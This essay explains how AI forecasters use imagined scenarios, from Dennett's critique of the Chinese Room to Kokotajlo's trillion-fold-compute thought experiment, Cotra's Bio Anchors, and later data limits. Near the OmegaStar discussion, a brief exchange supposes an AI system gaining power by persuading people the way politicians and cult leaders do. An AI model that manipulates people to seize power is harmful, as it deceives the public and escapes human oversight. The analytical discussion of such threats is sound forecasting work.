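# Forecasting AI with Imagined Scenarios, and How They Can Mislead

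## What intuition-pump scenarios are and how forecasters use them

An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular judgment, which the reader then applies to a real question. Some AI forecasts start from intuition pumps. For example, a reader might imagine that AI researchers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times more computing power, and consider what they would have built with it over the next few years. If it seems obvious to the reader that one of those projects would have changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, the reader has made a judgment about how much computing power such a change requires. A forecaster can turn that judgment into a probability and a date.

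Forecasters use imagined scenarios because nobody can run the real experiment. The method is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) illustrates it with the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge; if it bounces back, something beyond the edge stopped it, and that thing must also be in space. He concluded that space must be infinite. He followed the usual steps of imagining a situation, letting it run, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. Lucretius considered every outcome he could think of, but he missed the possibility that space is finite and yet has no edge, as the circumference of a circle is finite and has no end. Mathematicians have since learned to describe such spaces, so his conclusion does not follow.

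### Dennett's reply to the Chinese Room

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 while attacking a thought experiment by John Searle. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), Searle argued against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a program on paper. The man receives Chinese writing, follows the program's instructions for handling the shapes, and sends out answers that read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that no digital computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, since it has nothing that the man lacks (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*).

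In *The milk of human intentionality*, Dennett (1980) objected to how Searle had reached his conclusion. In a passage reprinted in the forum essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Dennett wrote that an intuition pump is typically "a persuader or pedagogical tool", not an "engine of discovery". He loved using such devices himself, but he complained that Searle's favourable intuitions came from a misleading presentation.

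Dennett thought Searle's scenario misled readers about the size of the program. They picture a person leafing quickly through a manual, but a program that imitated human language would run to billions of lines of code, as New Statesman (2024) summarises the objection. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed the point in a commentary published with Searle's paper in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I*. Searle starts with a man working by hand through an existing program of modest ability, which would already take days or months of tedious work. He then moves, without saying so, to a program that could pass the Turing test by holding a written conversation indistinguishable from a person's. Hofstadter and Dennett estimated that the "bits of paper" Searle mentions would then be millions, if not billions, of pages. They argued that anyone who pictures that many pages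 will see that nearly all the understanding lies in them and almost none in the man.

Their remedy was to treat a thought experiment as a machine with knobs and to turn them. They found five knobs on the Chinese Room and compared Searle's settings with those in a variant by the philosopher John Haugeland, in which a tiny operator keeps a woman's defective brain working by passing every signal between her neurons by hand.

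| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of single neurons |
| Size of the system | A room | A brain |
| Operator | Human-sized | Minute |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with the brain |

Searle's verdict changed with the details of the scenario. He disregarded anything the simulated Chinese speaker might claim about her own understanding, but granted that the woman with the defective brain understands, because her neurons keep the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett then imagined her brain enlarged to the size of the Earth and the operator slowed to human speed, and saw no reason why she should stop understanding.

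Haugeland's variant is less damaging to Searle than it looks, because it changes all five settings at once, including the material, and Searle's theory is that the material matters. He can therefore give different verdicts on paper and on neurons without contradicting himself. The variant does show that a reader's reaction may depend on the operator's size and speed, which are irrelevant to Searle's argument. To find out which setting produces a reaction, one has to change the settings one at a time.

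A single detail can change what readers conclude from a thought experiment. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white environment, and most readers agree that she learns something new on seeing a red tomato. In Dennett's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as about equally persuasive, Mary is shown a bright blue banana and at once protests that someone is tricking her, because her complete knowledge lets her recognise that the colour is wrong. Even a single word may matter. Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper", and Searle accused them of fabricating a quotation. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted the error but denied that it was deliberate. He later argued that if so small a change can decide whether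 a thought experiment works, its readers ought to know that.

The term soon became less negative. In *Intuition Pumps*, a chapter published by Brockman (1996), Dennett said that his first use of it had been derogatory, but that such stories are fine if people use them correctly and don't mistake them for arguments. In his 2013 book, *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he called some pumps excellent, some dubious and only a few deceptive. A good pump, he wrote, can produce a reliable intuition that keeps the reader from a tempting mistake, or one that still seems doubtful and so draws attention to what is wrong with the set-up. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a thought experiment is less useful the further it departs from reality. He was criticizing stories that break the laws of nature, such as one in which a cow gives birth to a perfect copy of a shark. A scenario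 in which researchers suddenly get much more computing power breaks no such law, but it is far from anything they have experienced.

Philosophers still disagree about how much intuition pumps can prove. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, think Dennett was too modest about them, and that pumps which draw on scientific findings can contribute to discovery. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett* disliked the word "intuition" because it treats judgments as mere hunches when they often rest on conceptual truths and on consistency. Fehige and Stuart (2014), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on thought experiments, describe two other views. Paul Thagard denies that made-up thought experiments are evidence and believes that they reinforce existing prejudices. John Norton holds that every thought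 experiment is an argument in disguise and has exactly the force of that argument once someone writes it out. Fehige and Stuart report that few philosophers accept Norton's account in general. Writing out the argument is still sensible in forecasting, because a forecast has to end in a number and other people can check premises more easily than a feeling of obviousness.

### Three forms in AI forecasting

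Forecasters of AI use three main kinds of scenario, which differ in what the author holds fixed.

- **Fixed resources.** The author grants researchers a stated amount of some resource, as in the trillion-fold scenario, and sketches imagined projects, meaning things that experts might build with it.
- **A changed organisation.** The author alters the conditions under which an organisation works, as the SlowCorp exercise does by giving an AI company much less time and fewer researchers, and asks how much its output would change.
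- **A dated story.** The author writes a narrative scenario, such as *AI 2027*, which follows AI and the world month by month along one path among many.

### The terms that forecasters use

Computing power is the resource that matters most in these scenarios, and forecasters count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations that its developers spend on adjusting its parameters, the numerical settings inside it, until its outputs fit the training data. For large language models a rule of thumb gives

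$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Twelve OOMs make a factor of a trillion, so "+12 OOMs" on top of GPT-3 would be about $3 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the post that sets out the trillion-fold scenario, cites an estimate that a language model the size of the human brain would need $10^{30}$ FLOP to match people at predicting the next word of a text. One of the post's imagined projects has $10^{34}$ FLOP, four OOMs more.

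A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the resources its developers spent on it. Researchers train models of many sizes, measure how badly each predicts text it has not seen before, and fit a curve such as

$$L(C) = E + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $E$ is the part of it that no amount of compute can remove, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers estimate from their data. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, each further OOM of compute would shrink the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and twelve OOMs would shrink it to a quarter of its original size. The formula gives only an error rate, so forecasters still have to judge what a model with that error rate could do in a laboratory or a company. One way to do this is to imagine projects the model might attempt.

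Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for this progress. If better methods since some base year have cut the computation needed for a given result to a tenth, then $10^{25}$ FLOP used today count as $10^{26}$ in that year's terms. A forecaster who asks when developers will have "enough" compute has to allow for both algorithmic progress and growth in the amount of computation.

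Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on consequences rather than particular abilities, two people may agree on everything an imagined system could do and still disagree on whether it would be transformative.

A team takes the inside view when it estimates its finishing date by adding up the tasks ahead of it, and the outside view when it looks up how long similar teams took. Scenarios consist of details of the case at hand, so they lean heavily towards the inside view.

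### What a scenario can contribute

The least demanding use of a scenario is to suggest a possibility. For example, someone who had assumed that more computing power would be useless without new ideas might read a sketch of a project that needs hardly any new ideas, and start to consider that possibility. The sketch has to be coherent and break no known constraint, but it can be quite unlikely.

Forecasters can also use a scenario to find the source of a disagreement. Two people go through the same imagined project step by step until they reach a point where they disagree. For example, one might be at least 75 per cent confident that the trends in language models will continue for another four orders of magnitude, while the other is much less confident. If settling that question would change either person's conclusion, they have found a crux and can look for evidence on it. This works even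 when the scenario is far-fetched.

Supplying a probability is a different matter, and it needs the most support. Take the fixed-resources form. Write $R$ for "developers have the stated resources early enough" and $T$ for "transformative AI arrives by the chosen year". Then

$$P(T) \geq P(R) \times P(T \mid R)$$

with an inequality because transformative AI might also arrive on fewer resources. Forecasters can argue about $P(R)$ with figures for chip prices, budgets and algorithmic progress. The scenario is there to supply $P(T \mid R)$, the chance of success given the resources, and this is where the reader's reaction enters the calculation. Suppose that $P(R)$ is 0.5. A reader who comes away 80 per cent convinced gets a forecast of at least 0.4, while one who comes away 30 per cent convinced gets 0.15, and nothing in the world need differ between them.

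A long list of imagined projects does not necessarily help. If five projects would fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is small. But a shared obstacle, such as a lack of suitable training data, could make several of them fail together, and then five projects may give hardly more assurance than one.

### Crediting experts with too much or too little

Readers can overestimate or underestimate what experts would achieve, and the Chinese Room can lead them into both mistakes. Searle answered one group of critics by having the man memorise the whole program. Hofstadter and Dennett replied that people find it hard enough to memorise a paragraph. Readers who accept Searle's step credit a person with an impossible feat, because the story covers it in half a sentence. Imagined AI projects carry the same risk. A sentence such as "the researchers then train the system on every video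 in the world" is quick to read and leaves out all the work in which the project might fail.

The same reader, with a thin manual in mind, is likely to credit the program with too little, because they cannot picture what a very large and intricate program could do. In forecasting, a reader makes this mistake when they cannot think how a problem would be solved and assume that specialists with years to work on it could not solve it either. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* stops adding to one imagined project with the remark "I'm out of ideas for now", though there is probably budget left over. A whole research field would presumably have got further than one writer. Lowering every probability that comes out of a scenario would therefore correct the first mistake but make this one worse.

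## A thought experiment about a trillion times more computing power

In March 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* on an online forum. Forecasters had long argued about whether transformative AI needs new ideas or just more computation. Kokotajlo found the argument too vague to settle. He thought some amount of computation would surely be enough, since researchers could at least use it to search through network designs until one worked. He therefore asked how likely it was that $10^{35}$ FLOP, a figure he took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, would be enough.

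### How Bio Anchors works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treated computation as the key bottleneck. This let her replace a vague question about progress with two narrower ones: how much computation would it take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when could developers afford it?

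Nobody knows how much it would take, so Cotra compared the task with several biological quantities, her "anchors".

- **A human lifetime.** If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, it does about $10^{24}$ in its first thirty years. Perhaps training a model takes a similar amount.
- **Evolution.** Cotra supposed that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed $10^{25}$ FLOP per second for a billion years, which comes to a little over $10^{41}$.
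- **The genome.** A transformative model might need as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, while doing as much computation per second as a brain.
- **Neural networks.** A model might do about as much computation per second as a brain and learn as inefficiently as the neural networks of 2020.

Cotra gave the neural-network anchor 65 per cent of her probability and split it into three versions with different horizons. The horizon is how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that runs a company may wait months. Roughly,

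$$C = F \times H \times S$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $F$ the FLOP that the model uses per "subjective second" (the time in which it handles what a person would handle in a second, such as three or four words of text), $H$ the horizon in subjective seconds and $S$ the number of training examples. Going from a horizon of one second to one of a day multiplies $C$ by 86,400, or nearly five OOMs, so this choice matters a great deal. Her medium-horizon version alone got 30 per cent, with a median near $10^{34.5}$ FLOP. She kept 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

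The combined distribution has its median near $10^{35}$ FLOP. Kokotajlo read this off her graph with a ruler and thought the true probability below $10^{35}$ was between 45 and 55 per cent.

To convert a FLOP requirement into a date, Cotra projected hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. She expected the cost of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending on one training run to rise over some decades to at most 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. A rough calculation shows how a requirement of $10^{35}$ FLOP leads to a date near 2050. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and cost perhaps \$5 million to train. Over thirty years, the price of computation would halve twelve times, a gain of 3.6 OOMs. One per cent of American GDP in 2050, after growth of 3 per cent a year, would be about \$500 billion, five OOMs more than GPT-3 cost. If better methods also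 halve the computation needed every three years, that adds another 3 OOMs. The total is 11.6 OOMs, enough to get from GPT-3 to about $10^{35}$ FLOP. Cotra's own model uses ranges instead of single values.

*Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of Bio Anchors for lay readers, calls it the most informative forecast of transformative AI the writer knew of. Kokotajlo also admired it. He spent months changing the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet to find out which of his disagreements with her mattered, and found that most hardly did. For example, he doubted that hardware prices would fall as slowly as she assumed, but restoring the historical rate brought her median only from the early 2050s to about 2045. The distribution over training compute mattered most, and he wrote his scenario to make people argue about it.

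### The five imagined projects

In the scenario, a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster. Kokotajlo later added that memory, bandwidth and everything else that computing needs grow by the same factor. DeepMind, which in reality spent about $10^{23}$ FLOP training its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, would have $10^{35}$ for AlphaStar's successor, and an ordinary academic experiment would get $10^{32}$ instead of $10^{20}$. Kokotajlo asked what people could build, and then how likely it was that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020. He suggested that readers spend five minutes listing their own ideas before looking at his.

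OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. AlphaStar had about $10^8$ parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses, and OmegaStar would be seven orders of magnitude larger. It would learn the 30,000 games sold in the online shop Steam, training on each for as long as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft. Kokotajlo hoped that so large a network would pick up skills that carry over from game to game. He also added word prediction across the whole internet, similar tasks with images and video, and conversations with billions of people. Some of the people he consulted worried that larger game-playing models might perform worse, because the training signal can fade as it passes through a big network.

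Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has $10^{17}$ parameters and trains on $10^{17}$ data points of text, audio and video. The public then writes a library of prompts that work like functions in a program. One splits a vague question into concrete ones, another drafts a plan, and another scores a text for accuracy. These functions can call one another, so one that writes articles might call one that checks facts, which in turn sends out search queries. Kokotajlo called this structure a "chinese-room bureaucracy". The developers then generate 50,000 of these bureaucracies, run each for 100 million calls, keep and vary the best ones, and repeat the process for 50,000 generations.

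Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is for people who think that neural networks lack some essential ingredient. Its builders would look for that ingredient by evolving creatures in a virtual world. Cotra estimates that a full rerun of evolution would take $10^{41}$ FLOP, so the builders would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo proposed starting from large-brained land animals, making big brains easier to maintain, raising the mutation rate and scattering monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a puzzle. He estimated that starting from large-brained animals would save one or two OOMs, but he gave no figures for the other changes, which would have to save another four or five.

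Skunkworks applies the same kind of search to engineering. An evolutionary program had already designed an antenna for a NASA spacecraft. In tests on a mock-up, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of conventional ones. The evolved design took about three person-months of work instead of five. In Skunkworks, each simulation would use a million times more computation, and the program would try 1,000 variants over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this would be transformative, but he thought it might help to design nanomachines or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build.

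In Neuromorph, researchers scan a human brain, build a simulation that resembles the scan, and fill in what the scanner missed with random but biologically plausible details. The first simulated brains would probably produce gibberish. The researchers let each one run for a simulated year, hoping it will learn as an infant does, then adjust the set-up and try again.

Kokotajlo warned that he was not an AI scientist and expected his answers to overestimate what experts could do in some ways and underestimate it in others. A commenter soon gave an example of an underestimate, noting that the list omitted using the computation to search for better learning algorithms, which the commenter considered more promising than enlarging existing networks. Kokotajlo also asked readers to imagine each project as the best version of itself, built by people with experience of smaller ones. The drawback is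 that a reader who notices a flaw in OmegaStar can always suppose that the experts would fix it, and nothing in the scenario limits how often the reader can do this.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Neuromorph's cost is easy to check. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed mathematical description of how a neuron fires, takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, and a human brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons. A year has $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, and 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains make $10^{10}$ runs:

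$$1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{11} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{10} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{34} \text{ FLOP}$$

Kokotajlo rounded the computation needed for one simulated year up to $10^{25}$ FLOP, which brought the project's total to the full $10^{35}$ FLOP available. The project fits within that limit with or without the rounding. Even if each neuron took ten times as much computation to simulate, $10^{35}$ FLOP would be enough for about 51,000 generations of 51,000 brains. The calculation doesn't show whether any number of such runs would find a brain that works.

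For Amp(GPT-7), the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a training cost of $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Kokotajlo put it at $10^{34}$, apparently leaving out the six. He did use six FLOP when he costed the evolutionary search, where, as a commenter pointed out, two would have been right. Training a network takes a forward pass to compute its output and a backward pass, about twice as expensive, to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass. If one call processes one token, the search costs

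$$2 \times 10^{17} \times 10^{8} \times 50{,}000 \times 50{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{34} \text{ FLOP}$$

as against $1.5 \times 10^{35}$ with a factor of six. The correction saves half an OOM, which is little in a scenario about twelve. It happens to bring the whole project down from about twice the budget to $1.1 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP, close to what the fairy provides.

The same commenter's more important point is that a call that reads a web page or drafts a plan uses hundreds or thousands of tokens, not one. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search alone would use 500 times the compute budget. With the $4 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP left after training, the developers could run about 1,400 bureaucracies over 1,400 generations. That may still be plenty, but it shows that the scenario's striking numbers depend only loosely on the budget.

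### From a reaction to a date

Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI arriving in the scenario at 90 per cent. He would have answered 99 per cent on his inside view alone, since he couldn't describe any reasonably plausible way for all five projects, and others he hadn't thought of, to fail. He considered that obviously overconfident and lowered it to allow for unknown difficulties and other people's disagreement. Readers who answered the poll in his post largely agreed with him, though he had expected many answers between 10 and 50 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they were volunteers who had just read five vivid descriptions.

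He then fed the answer into Cotra's model. Let $F(x)$ be her probability that $x$ FLOP is enough, so that $F(10^{35}) = 0.5$. Suppose that a reader says 80 per cent instead and otherwise accepts her curve. The simplest change keeps its shape below $10^{35}$ FLOP and scales it up:

$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{0.8}{0.5}\,F(x) = 1.6\,F(x) \qquad \text{for } x \leq 10^{35}$$

Cotra's old 30th percentile therefore becomes the 48th, nearly the new median, since $1.6 \times 0.30 = 0.48$. Her model assigns each year an amount of computation that developers could afford, so percentiles of compute carry over to dates. Her original forecast reached 30 per cent a little after 2040 and 50 per cent a little after 2050, so raising one answer from 50 to 80 per cent makes the median about ten years earlier.

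Kokotajlo thought ten years was conservative. His own answer was higher than 80 per cent, and the simple scaling also creates an odd drop in the curve. It makes everything below $10^{35}$ FLOP 1.6 times as likely and everything above it 0.4 times as likely, so the probability density falls to a quarter of its value at the amount he happened to choose. Smoothing out this drop by moving probability to lower amounts gives a still earlier date.

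The scenario doesn't quite match the quantity in Cotra's model. She asked what could be achieved with 2020's knowledge, and counted new ideas separately as algorithmic progress. But researchers who spent five years experimenting on computers a trillion times faster would presumably come up with some of those ideas. A reader who includes these discoveries in an estimate and then uses it in Cotra's model counts part of the algorithmic progress twice.

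### What +12 OOMs imply for the next six

In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Adam reported that he and two fellow reviewers, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, found the projects worrying and broadly accepted that the projects should shift probability towards $10^{35}$ FLOP or less. But they thought the argument mattered only if developers could get twelve more OOMs soon, a claim Kokotajlo had not defended. Bandwidth, for example, grows much more slowly than raw computing power.

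Kokotajlo answered that he didn't expect anything like twelve orders of magnitude more computing power soon. He argued that someone who becomes confident that twelve would be enough has to move probability from "more than twelve" to smaller amounts, and that some of it should go to amounts developers could reach within a decade or so.

Adam wasn't persuaded. He asked why showing how to make something for $10^{12}$ dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be made for $10^6$. Kokotajlo replied with the example of a bridge near his home town. A person who knows nothing about bridges might guess that it needs anything from $10^2$ to $10^9$ tons of steel. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they can rule out the higher guesses, and all the remaining ones become more likely, including 100 tons.

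Another participant in the discussion used two coins to show that scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion doesn't always work. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The player then learns that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two chances would give 67 and 33 per cent, but the right answer is 50 and 50, because the second coin's result doesn't change the chances for the first. Likewise, a forecaster may believe that transformative AI will arrive with relatively little compute only if existing methods turn out to combine unexpectedly well. Evidence that brute force works at $10^{35}$ FLOP hardly changes the chance of that, so most of the probability freed by ruling out larger amounts should go to amounts not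 far below $10^{35}$.

Kokotajlo replied that his projects would work almost as well with eleven OOMs as with twelve, and nearly as well with ten, so they are also evidence that smaller amounts would be enough. He added that a person who gives 80 per cent to twelve OOMs or fewer but only 20 per cent to six or fewer must put 60 percentage points on the six OOMs in between and then almost nothing on the thirteenth. He thought nobody knows enough about AI to justify such a narrow peak. The participant with the coins agreed that the lower amounts should gain some probability, though less than a proportional share.

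This affects the ten-year shift, which relied on proportional scaling. If all 30 extra points instead go to the stretch between Cotra's old 30th percentile and $10^{35}$ FLOP, the 20 points there become 50. The new median then falls at the old 38th percentile, or roughly 2044 when interpolating between her dates, so the shift is about six years. It would disappear only if the extra probability were placed right at $10^{35}$ FLOP, and Kokotajlo's point about narrow peaks is a good reason not to do that.

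### Inputs without outcomes

A forum reviewer liked Kokotajlo's question but not his answers. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computation it would take. This assumes that the technology is a sensible use of that much computation, although the same resources might produce something better, or fewer resources might produce the same result. Starting from the resources avoids this assumption. But the reviewer complained that Kokotajlo described only what goes into each project, leaving readers to work out how huge numbers lead to remarkable results, which the examples ought to illustrate. The reviewer thought little would be lost by replacing all five examples with one sentence saying that researchers could greatly enlarge language models, game-playing systems, artificial life, engineering simulations and brain simulations.

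The reviewer scaled Amp down to the $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to train GPT-3. With that much compute, about 1,600 bureaucracies could evolve over 1,600 generations, each running for roughly one subjective day instead of three years. (The review gives 10,000 calls per run in one passage and $10^5$ in another; the larger figure matches the one-day runs and uses all the compute.) Nobody had bothered to do this with GPT-3. Kokotajlo hadn't offered a relation between the number of generations and what the bureaucracies can do, so one can't tell whether 1,600 generations are too few and 50,000 enough.

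Adam had a similar worry about why Amp centred on GPT-7 rather than GPT-8 or GPT-9. Past trends might justify expecting further gains on tasks where GPT-3 had improved sharply, but not on tasks where it had improved little. Adam thought that the post's references contained most of the missing argument, and that readers shouldn't have to find it themselves. Some of those references were shaky. The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOP for human-level word prediction came from an extrapolation that Lukas Finnveden, who commented on a draft, called "pretty weird". His own version gave about $10^{27}$ FLOP if progress on the relevant tests continued, and $10^{30}$ if it slowed down on one of them.

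Kokotajlo conceded much of this. He could have used scaling laws, or AlphaStar's strength at StarCraft, to argue that the projects would achieve something specific. He left that out partly because he lacked space and time, and he hoped readers would start a discussion by objecting to specific designs. He was also reluctant to publish a persuasive recipe for powerful AI. He chose twelve orders of magnitude rather than six partly so that the projects would be further from anything people could soon build, although he thought six would have supported much the same argument.

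A later commenter did object to a specific design, OmegaStar, because it practises on games that take thousands of actions, in worlds much simpler than the real one. The commenter argued that a system that could seize power would have to plan over billions of actions, and that training it might take several orders of magnitude more compute. Kokotajlo expected a system that had mastered thousands of games to close much of that gap without extra training. He added that a dangerous system needn't control robots or fight a war, since it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and cult leaders do. Their disagreement is a factual one about how well skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. Cotra's short and long horizons rest on different answers to the same question.

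### The worm that should have cost three dollars

The sharpest objection to Neuromorph came from a commenter who scaled it down. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating them for one day, in 100 generations of 100 worms, costs

$$302 \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{4} \approx 3 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

which was about \$3 worth of computation at the time. If the method had a good chance of producing a human-level mind for $10^{35}$ FLOP, why had nobody used it to make a convincing worm? The commenter knew of none, though a genetic algorithm had produced some wormlike behaviour in 2005.

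Kokotajlo ranked Neuromorph as the least likely of his five projects to succeed, though he gave it better than even odds. He expected the search to find something that worked about as well as an ordinary neural network of the same size and then improve it, rather than copy a particular mind. He also argued that a worm may be harder to simulate than a human, neuron for neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could give each one special instructions. Human genes can't do this for a hundred billion neurons and must rely on more general rules. The commenter replied that even if a worm neuron were a hundred times harder to simulate, the experiment would cost \$300.

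The commenter's main objection was the general one that a project like Neuromorph leaves many details unspecified. If the researchers pick something for each, they'll probably get gibberish, and if they search every possibility, they'll run out of computation. The commenter couldn't say which detail would cause trouble, and wouldn't have changed their mind if Kokotajlo had rebutted each suggestion. They said that some details would be "devilishly difficult" and that researchers would find out which by running into them. They felt much the same about the other four projects.

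Kokotajlo answered that neural networks "want to work", meaning they tend to learn something even when their designers get many details wrong. That is true of much of machine learning, and it makes it less likely that the search would produce nothing but gibberish, but it doesn't show that the search would find anything better than an ordinary network. The worm remains a good test because expense can't explain the lack of a working simulation. Still, the reason could be that nobody had tried this crude approach. Neuroscientists want to understand the worm, and they would learn little from a network that merely wriggles. Neither of the two had read enough of the literature to say, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate for Neuromorph a little.

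### The revision to 80 per cent

After talking to several sceptics, Kokotajlo lowered his overall answer from 90 to 80 per cent and published the steps. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the scaling laws would level off too early, and an 80 per cent chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail in that case. OmegaStar would probably fail with it, so he put the chance of losing both at about 15 per cent. He treated the fate of the other three projects as independent and gave a 30 per cent chance that none of them would work. Next he allowed 10 per cent for the possibility that transformative tasks really do need training over long horizons, as some of Cotra's anchors assume, in which case twelve OOMs might buy no more than impressive chatbots. Unknown difficulties got 5 per cent. Multiplying these together gives

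$$(1 - 0.15 \times 0.30) \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.82$$

These figures are as subjective as the original 90 per cent, but a critic can dispute each of them separately. Kokotajlo said he could easily be talked into a 40 per cent chance, instead of 15, that Amp and OmegaStar would fail. That change alone lowers the result to 75 per cent. If the other three projects, Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph, were also twice as likely to fail when those two do, the result would be 65 per cent. On his original figures, these three projects raise the first bracket only from 0.85 to about 0.96, but with only the first change, they raise it from 0.60 to 0.88. The result then depends much more on them, and Kokotajlo had expressed doubts about two of the three.

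Some of the people he consulted also felt that 80 per cent was right, but lowered it to 50 because things usually turn out harder than they look. Kokotajlo refused to make this correction because he believed that the opposite biases, such as wanting to appear respectable and being reluctant to say anything weird, were probably stronger. He offered no measurements of either. He also said that hearing the sceptics' arguments had made him more confident that he was basically right, since he now knew them and didn't find them strong.

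### Ten to the seventeenth data points

Kokotajlo listed a shortage of training data among the unknown difficulties. The Compute Fairy multiplies memory and bandwidth along with speed, but doesn't provide more text or video. With later research, we can say how much the shortage matters for a model trained on $10^{17}$ data points.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data. They concluded that developers should increase both at about the same rate, which in practice meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-7 would have only one token for each of its $10^{17}$ parameters. At 20 to one, it would need $2 \times 10^{18}$ tokens and $1.2 \times 10^{36}$ FLOP, twelve times the training budget of $10^{35}$ FLOP. A developer using exactly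 that budget would choose a model about a third as large and train it on about six times as much data as Kokotajlo planned.

The same experiments produced a formula for a model's error, or loss, in predicting text:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

As before, $N$ and $D$ are the numbers of parameters and tokens, and 1.69 is the part of the loss that can't be removed. The formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.70 for GPT-7. Kokotajlo, working from earlier scaling laws, had put GPT-7's loss at a quarter of GPT-3's and invited readers to imagine an improvement twice as big as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Under the newer formula, the loss can't fall nearly that far because it can't go below 1.69, but GPT-7 would remove about 97 per cent of the removable part of GPT-3's loss. It is hard to say what such a model could do, and these estimates extrapolate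 the formula to a model millions of times larger than any used to fit it.

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ tokens, with a range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$. GPT-7 would need more than 300 times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole stock is enough for a model of $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ parameters, which takes about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train, five OOMs more than GPT-3. Text written by people would therefore run out with seven of the twelve OOMs unused.

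Kokotajlo did include video and audio. If a model turned each second of video into 100 tokens, $10^{17}$ tokens would take $10^{15}$ seconds of footage, or about a thousand years of uploads to YouTube at 500 hours a minute. At 10,000 tokens per second, ten years of uploads would be enough. So there might be enough data if developers encoded video in great detail and the model learned something useful from that detail. Even with only $3 \times 10^{14}$ tokens of text, a very large model would, by the formula, remove about 88 per cent of GPT-3's removable error.

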